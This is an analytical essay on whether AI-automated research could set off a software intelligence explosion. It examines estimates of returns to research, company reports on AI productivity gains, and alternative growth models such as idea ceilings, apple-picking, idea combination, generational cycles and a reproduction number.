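In 2025 Ho and Whitfill gave central values for the returns to research of 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* they consider such figures suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models omit important features of research. They conclude that targeted experiments would be more informative than another analysis of historical trends. The most recent estimate, Tadepalli's efficiency return of 1.07 from October 2026, is barely above the threshold.

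These estimates provide less independent support than their number suggests. Eth and Davidson take their values for five kinds of software from Erdil and colleagues, and Forethought's later study draws heavily on the same group's work. A mistake in how Epoch AI counted computer vision researchers would affect all of these estimates.

### What counts as research effort

Most of the estimates measure research effort by headcount, but company headcounts include people who sell, recruit and answer customers. If sales teams grow faster than research teams, research staff has grown more slowly than headcount, and r is higher than estimated. Researchers hired during rapid expansion may also be less productive than those already there, which would push r up further.

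The estimate of r also depends on who counts as working in the field. For a chess engine, Erdil and colleagues say one could count the people who work on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow count starts near zero and can grow far faster, so it gives a lower r. The choice is similar for language models. Thousands of university researchers publish ideas that the leading companies use, and their number has grown more slowly than those companies' staff.

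Leaving out computing raises the estimate of r, whereas most errors in headcount lower it. Suppose efficiency triples each year and staff doubles, so that r is 1.58 if research effort is measured by staff alone. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that salaries are about a third of the cost of developing models and that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. If the other two thirds of research spending went to experiments and grew as fast as the stock of chips, research effort would grow about 2.8-fold a year and r would fall to 1.07. If computing made up nine tenths of the budget, r would be 0.96.

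Purchased data is another missing input. Companies now pay for expert answers, practice tasks and carefully filtered text, and Cunningham and colleagues mention an argument that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. If so, some of the apparently high return to researchers is a return to spending on data, which more AI researchers would not automatically supply.

The two growth rates may also come from different years. The usual estimate for language models covers training efficiency from 2012 to 2023, while the staff figures cover 2022 to 2025. Leading companies stopped publishing how much computing they used to train their models, so there are few reliable efficiency estimates for models released since 2024. Even for earlier models, analysts calculated efficiency as the improvement in performance that the growth of computing could not explain, so gains that appear only at large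 scale can be mistaken for gains from research.

The research input itself changed abruptly in 2026. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July, it reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not publish the starting share, so the rise could have been from 0.01% to 1%, which would barely affect research effort, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would change how the whole company works.

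For their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that this spending is still a small part of the budget, but it could matter. If coding models took an average of 5% of research spending over those six months, and their use grew 100-fold, they would raise the growth of research effort from 3-fold to about 4.5-fold a year. Dividing the log of a 3-fold efficiency gain by the log of 4.5 gives an r of 0.73. At an average of 1%, r is 0.93.

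These low values are not evidence that returns have fallen. A sudden increase in one input takes the economy off its balanced path, and in the model a burst of research effort first shows up as faster progress. Until that appears in the data, the division understates r. The usual method is therefore least reliable just when AI begins to do a noticeable share of the research.

### How much research does a better model add?

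With AI doing only part of the work, a high r is not enough for acceleration. Better software also has to produce more capable models, and more capable models have to increase research effort. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of these links:

r × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (extra capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

Their threshold of about 15% more research effort per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index comes from this condition. In data on past models, tripling training compute raised a model's score by about 7.1 points, and they assume that tripling software efficiency has the same effect. Each point then corresponds to a continuously compounded efficiency increase of 1/6.5, or about 15%, and if r is 1, research effort has to grow at the same rate.

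Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so according to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive. They found almost no direct evidence on this. Their note, published by METR, where two of them work, describes the calibration as very loose and a first draft.

Their figure of 9% a point uses a longer comparison, starting in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. It spreads the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported, in a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, over the 16 points gained since then:

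4^(1/16) = 1.09

The total gain of 16 points is equivalent to making software about 12 times as efficient, so research effort would have had to rise 12-fold to reach the threshold. It rose at most fourfold, which on a logarithmic scale is 56% of the increase that acceleration requires.

Cunningham and colleagues say little about why they think the fourfold figure is too high, but other evidence they cite supports their view. In METR's early 2026 survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. These figures are also self-assessments, and people may misjudge their own speed. A 2025 experiment found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

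The survey also asked about people's own work, which is only one part of research. If salaries are a third of the research budget, a fourfold gain in human work multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6, or 3% per point. This assumes the laboratory can make full use of faster staff, and the gain is smaller if experiments are the bottleneck.

These comparisons all assume that r is 1. The next table varies both the returns and the increase in research effort over the 16 points. A value above 1 means that progress accelerates.

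| r | 1.4-fold | 2-fold | 4-fold | 8-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 (chess) | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 1.26 (vision) | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| 1.89 (language models) | 0.26 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 1.60 |

If r is 1.89, the value for language models, a true fourfold productivity gain would be just enough for acceleration. With the more believable twofold gain, acceleration would require an r above 3.5. The conclusion that the loop is not yet strong enough is therefore fairly robust to r if the self-reported gains are exaggerated, but much less so if engineers really are four times as productive and their productivity carries over to research as a whole.

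Averaging over 16 points also hides any recent change. If the first eight points had no effect on research and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, each recent point would have added 19%, which is above the threshold even with r at 1. Acceleration has already begun only if the last eight points produced at least about a 3.4-fold gain.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to keep growing, as it has since the earliest GPT models, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In METR's note, two of them write that they know of many possible bottlenecks but do not find the evidence for any overwhelming.

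### What the developers report

AI companies publish more about AI's role in research than they did a few years ago, but they choose the measures themselves and outsiders cannot check them.

Anthropic published the most detailed account in June 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the company says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, and that its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. An eightfold rise in research effort over 16 points would still be slightly below the threshold if r is 1. But code is a poor measure of research, because AI makes it easy to write long programs, extra tests and tools that a person would not have bothered with, so lines of code can grow much faster than useful discoveries.

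The same account compares people and models on research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. Making these decisions is closer to the ability that Tadepalli and others expect to be scarce. The 64% rate does not measure how much faster research goes, because some decisions matter far more than others. On AI research benchmarks in recent system cards, models usually do better than people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimization problem, but they still fail most complex debugging problems.

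Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it has not yet built an AI system that can design and develop its own successor, and that doing so is not inevitable. It also keeps an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. The index doesn't measure how much more research gets done, which is what matters for the growth model, because a company could hand a task to AI without finishing it any sooner.

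The pace of progress is more informative because it reflects every bottleneck. Around the release of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported finding no sustained doubling in that pace. In the idea production function with λ = 0.6, a fourfold rise in research effort should make progress about 2.3 times as fast before new ideas become harder to find. If people are a third of the research budget, the engineers' fourfold gain raises research effort only 1.6 times, which should make progress about 1.3 times as fast. Anthropic's finding fits the smaller figure better. It would also fit a true fourfold rise if λ were below 0.5, or if Anthropic's measure of pace were too noisy to detect a doubling that had just begun.

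## Do other models of discovery give the same answer?

All of these estimates of r assume that the idea production function describes research correctly. Other models describe discovery differently. In some, AI researchers still set off accelerating growth. In others, progress comes in a burst that fades, speeds up without reaching a singularity, or even slows down as AI does more of the work.

### If ideas never get harder to find

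Romer's version of the equation sets β to zero. With λ = 1 and R = C × A, the growth rate of software efficiency is

g = δ C A

so any sustained growth in the number of AI researchers accelerates progress. On a fixed stock of chips, software that starts out improving fast enough to triple in a year becomes infinite after about 11 months. The semi-endogenous equation is therefore the more cautious of the two, and unlike Romer's it fits a period in which human researchers multiplied and growth stayed steady.

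### When researchers spread over more products

Second-wave growth models, also called Schumpeterian models, explain that history without making ideas harder to find. They keep Romer's assumption for each single product, so that the efficiency of making it grows at

g = δ R / N

where N is the number of products. Each entrepreneur needs a monopoly on some invention to recover the cost of developing it, so a larger population of researchers develops more products. N rises with R, and research effort per product stays the same.

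Suppose one million researchers work on 1,000 products and improve each by 2% a year. If AI raises the number of researchers to ten million and the number of products rises to 10,000, each product still improves by 2% a year. Consumers get a one-time gain from the extra variety. If the number of products stays at 1,000, each improves by 20% a year.

In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell asks what AI would do in such an economy. He worried that researchers in the effective altruism movement, who wrote many of the AI forecasts, had relied almost entirely on semi-endogenous models. But he also found a problem with the second-wave models. If a growing range of products dilutes research, a shrinking range should concentrate it. In nearly all of these models, large enough quantities of the remaining products make up for the lost variety, so an economy with a constant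 population could produce infinite output in an arbitrarily short time by cutting its range of products quickly enough. Trammell finds this implausible, partly because any country, or even a single firm, could have tried it.

Young's 1998 model avoids the problem by assuming that extra researchers on one product soon add almost nothing. In the extreme case, the efficiency of making a product cannot grow faster than some maximum rate, however many people or AI systems work on it. Full automation still speeds up growth, because machines can build more machines. If capital initially grows by 10% a year and efficiency improves at a maximum rate of 2% a year, capital growth reaches 20% a year after 35 years and 40% after 70. Growth rises without limit, but output stays finite at every date, as in the Type I explosion of Aghion and colleagues. In the semi-endogenous model, the same degree of automation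 would produce a singularity, because AI researchers would also make efficiency improve faster.

The alternative is to accept the strange implication and conclude that past growth was extremely inefficient because each entrepreneur reinvented something slightly different. Automated researchers could then produce very fast growth by coordinating on a narrow range of products, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of several generations ago and could not copy themselves. Trammell considers this much less plausible than a maximum rate of improvement.

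Bloom and colleagues' data on single crops and computer chips count against second-wave models. But Philippe Aghion and others replied in 2025 that firms may drop a product once it becomes hard to improve and switch to a new one with more room for improvement. Research productivity could then fall for every existing product without falling for the economy as a whole. Trammell's best guess is that rising difficulty explains most, but not all, of the fall in research productivity.

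Dilution matters less for the software loop than for the whole economy, because a company that puts a million AI researchers to work on one language model has no reason to spread them over new products. A maximum rate of improvement would matter more. If no team, however large, could improve a model's software faster than a certain rate, software progress would accelerate to that rate and then stay there.

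### When ideas run out

In the idea production function, ideas get harder to find but never run out. Ord points out that this is a by-product of using a simple power of A, and that more flexible equations can bring progress to a stop. One way to add a ceiling, Ā, is

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β) (1 − A/Ā)

The last factor is close to 1 while software is far from the ceiling and falls to zero as software approaches it.

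In the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, software starts out tripling in efficiency every year, and without a ceiling its efficiency becomes infinite after 9.1 years. If software can become at most a million times better, growth accelerates for about 6.2 years, until software is improving at a rate of about 23-fold a year. Software is then at one eleventh of its maximum efficiency, and growth slows from there. By that time it has already gone through more than 16 of the roughly 20 doublings available, so the ceiling has very little effect on most of the improvement.

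The ceiling could be far below the limits of physics. Ord lists several lower ceilings, such as the best performance that neural networks or silicon chips can reach and the lack of training data on some subjects. An explosion could also stall because of flaws in the AI system that started it, so two explosions could end at different levels.

A ceiling on model capabilities would not stop the software loop in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic efficiency could keep accelerating even if capabilities did not.

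### Discoveries within AI's reach

AI could also run out of discoveries long before people do. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to harvesting a tree. People can reach every apple, though slowly. An AI agent picks quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is

z e^(−k_H x_H − k_A x_A) + (1 − z) e^(−k_H x_H)

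where z is the share within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and k_H and k_A measure how fast each finds apples per dollar. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick. The second is the high ones, which only people can.

Suppose the agent can reach only the low half of the apples and finds them 20 times as fast per dollar as people do. A laboratory should then spend only on the agent until it has picked about 95% of the low apples, and afterwards go back to paying people. Up to that point, the agent's work would have cost 4.4 times as much with human researchers. A second run with the same spending would be worth only a thirteenth as much, because few low apples remain.

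People in this model pick a constant fraction of the remaining apples per dollar. Once they take over the picking again, progress returns to its old rate, but from a better position. A new agent therefore gives a one-time jump, much as a permanent increase in the share of people doing research gives a level effect in the semi-endogenous model.

The prediction differs from the software loop's because this model has two kinds of undiscovered ideas. The idea production function represents all knowledge with a single number, A, so a million AI researchers can always find the next idea, even if it takes them longer. In this model, the next idea may be one that agents can't find, however many there are.

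Cunningham and Shetty collected examples of agents that improve on human work, but mostly in shallow ways. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent spend about two days improving the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes, and the 20 or so that helped improved training time by about 11% in total. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, two patches from AI systems each saved about 1% of the time, while Muon, a new training method invented by people, saved 21%. Other results were larger. For example, one AI system made a routine used to predict protein shapes over 15% faster than the best human version. The examples date from April 2026 or earlier, so the agents are weaker than current ones. Cunningham and Shetty are also unsure how far those agents could get, since they put the gain at about a week of professional work in one place and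 about a month in another.

Stronger agents have a longer reach, so each new generation can start another burst. If each doubling of an agent's time horizon lets it improve the next generation by more than one doubling, the bursts grow and AI progress becomes explosive without human help. If each doubling leads to only 0.8 of a doubling in the next generation, the total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 doublings. Agents become 32 times better, then stop improving until people find something new. In the software loop with r = 0.8, progress slows but never stops.

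Which of these happens depends on how many easy improvements remain at each height of the tree. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that agents will do better at improving the instructions and tools around a model, where they can test ideas cheaply, than at improving pre-training, where full-scale tests are slow and expensive. Their simplest model leaves out human discoveries that expose new low apples. If such discoveries are common, people and agents would alternate in making improvements, and overall progress could look smooth.

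### When AI changes which ideas people combine

Economists often describe a new idea as a combination of old ones. Thomas Edison's plan for electric lighting in homes, for example, combined the light bulb with the way companies already distributed gas. If AI changes which combinations researchers try, increasing the use of AI can reduce knowledge.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose how different the ideas they combine should be. Combinations of distant ideas succeed less often but add more to knowledge when they do. A successful firm earns monopoly profits until the next innovation displaces it. AI does a share of the research tasks, which makes every combination easier, especially distant ones. This alone would lead firms to combine more distant ideas.

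AI also helps every competitor, so innovations arrive more often and each monopoly is shorter. A firm that makes a distant combination faces a further risk, because it opens a new field in which rivals can find the innovation that replaces its own. When automation is high enough, the threat of replacement can outweigh AI's help with distant ideas, and firms turn to safer, more incremental research.

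The growth rate of knowledge is the frequency of innovations times the logarithm of the improvement each one brings. If firms switch from innovations that raise knowledge by 50% to ones that raise it by 20%, innovations must arrive 2.2 times as often to keep growth the same. In the main simulation of Bazzichi and colleagues, the distance between ideas starts to fall once AI does about 80% of research tasks, but innovations become frequent enough that knowledge growth keeps rising. In another simulation, distant innovations open up more opportunities for rivals, and new firms enter more easily. Distance then peaks at 25% automation, and knowledge growth peaks at about 70% and slows beyond that.

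The slowdown depends on the assumption that distant combinations help rivals more than nearby ones do. If every innovation opened up the same number of opportunities, more automation would always lead firms to more distant ideas. Bazzichi and colleagues chose the simulation's values for illustration rather than estimating them from data. The evidence they cite on the direction of research is mixed. Hao and colleagues found that natural scientists who use AI publish three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein structures, increased basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown.

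In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, Mi, Xie and colleagues (2025) model AI as sorting knowledge and people as recombining it. AI condenses the existing stock of knowledge, and better AI condenses it further. Human researchers are most productive with an intermediate amount of knowledge, because too much overwhelms them and too little makes them miss useful connections. For example, engineers adapted the grooves in the space shuttle's runways to make highways safer, but an AI tool built for road design might have discarded the runway research as irrelevant.

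If researchers have more knowledge than they can handle, better AI makes them more productive. But if AI already filters that knowledge heavily, a sudden improvement in AI removes more of what they need. The same number of researchers then makes slower progress, and growth falls unless more people move into research.

Mi and colleagues describe this in their abstract as innovation slowing down, but their long-run result is narrower. On a balanced growth path, faster AI progress always means faster economic growth, though each researcher's output can fall. For example, if AI progress speeds up from 2% to 3% a year, growth rises in proportion, and each researcher becomes 10% less productive, the economy needs about 67% more researchers.

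Neither model can test whether accumulable researchers cause an explosion, because research success does not increase the supply of AI in either one. Bazzichi and colleagues assume that the price of AI rises in step with wages, and Mi and colleagues assume that AI improves at a fixed rate, whatever researchers achieve. The models do include two effects that might make more research effort produce less knowledge than the idea production function implies, and adding either effect to the software loop would weaken its feedback.

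### When progress comes in generations

The software loop also assumes that each improvement immediately helps find the next. In Ord's model, each generation of AI systems takes time to build its successor, so a singularity is possible only if that time shrinks toward zero quickly enough. If the tenth generation takes a tenth as long as the first, the hundredth takes a hundredth as long, and so on, the total time still grows without limit and no singularity occurs.

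Suppose each generation makes software 50% better, the first takes six months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The infinite series would take five years. The next table compares this with a case in which no generation can take less than one month.

| | No minimum time | Minimum of one month |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of progress at the start | About 2.3-fold a year | About 2.3-fold a year |
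| Software after 50 months | About 1,000 times better | About 1,000 times better |
| Rate of progress after 50 months | Still accelerating | Constant at 130-fold a year |
| Software after 60 months | Infinite | About 57,000 times better |

The two cases are identical for the first 50 months. Ord expects a real intelligence explosion to resemble the case with a minimum time, and then to level off as software approaches a ceiling.

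Growth can keep accelerating after generations stop getting shorter if later generations bring larger percentage gains, so rising growth rates are weak evidence of an approaching singularity. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report how long their generations take. These reports would at least show whether generations were still getting shorter, which is the main source of acceleration in his model.

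### Feedback against rising difficulty

Epidemiologists ask how many people each infected person goes on to infect. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar reproduction number for AI research:

reproduction number = (feedback × share passed on) / rising difficulty

Feedback is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity. The share passed on is the part of that gain that survives testing, review and training to reach the next system. Rising difficulty is how much harder the gain makes further progress. When these combine to a value above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and below 1 its effect dies out.

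The reproduction number is closely related to the return to research, r. In the software loop, the feedback is λ and the rising difficulty is β, so the reproduction number equals r if the next system receives the whole gain. If it receives only three quarters of the gain, a return of 1.2 gives a reproduction number of 0.9.

In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress but leaves the reproduction number unchanged. Fast progress is therefore not evidence of a self-amplifying loop, and a loop that has just become self-amplifying may look ordinary. Cycle length also limits the speed of amplification, because a small lead is multiplied by at most the reproduction number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and half-year cycles, the lead grows by at most 44% a year, however much research the laboratory does.

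The largest difference from the software loop, where difficulty stays constant, is that Burtsev assumes difficulty rises without limit as AI approaches the best the current kind of technology can achieve. The reproduction number therefore eventually falls below 1, however high it was before. A new kind of AI could move the frontier outward and start another period of amplification.

He simulates this with a capability scale that runs from 0 today to 1 at the frontier. He places human-level general AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. He sets the pace without feedback so that human-level AI arrives in 2050, in line with a survey of experts. The table shows how long the model takes to reach each level from 2026.

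| Highest reproduction number | Years to 0.5 | Years to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24 | 96 |
| 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Even the weakest feedback, far below the threshold, brings the second level forward by 22 years. In the next row, the reproduction number is barely above 1, and only for part of the way to 0.5, but the second level arrives 71 years sooner than without feedback. As in the model with growing computing, the results don't change abruptly when the reproduction number passes 1. Burtsev has no direct estimates of the feedback or of how difficulty rises, so he presents the years as consequences of his assumptions, not as forecasts.

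Companies also learn from each other. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and a gain at one feeds into the other's research with a strength of 0.4, neither loop would sustain itself alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. In one of Burtsev's simulations, three companies that share improvements freely take 2.8 years to go from 0.5 to 0.8, compared with 6.1 years for three secretive ones, even though the open companies do 20% less research. A return to research below 1, measured inside one company, could therefore understate the feedback across the industry.
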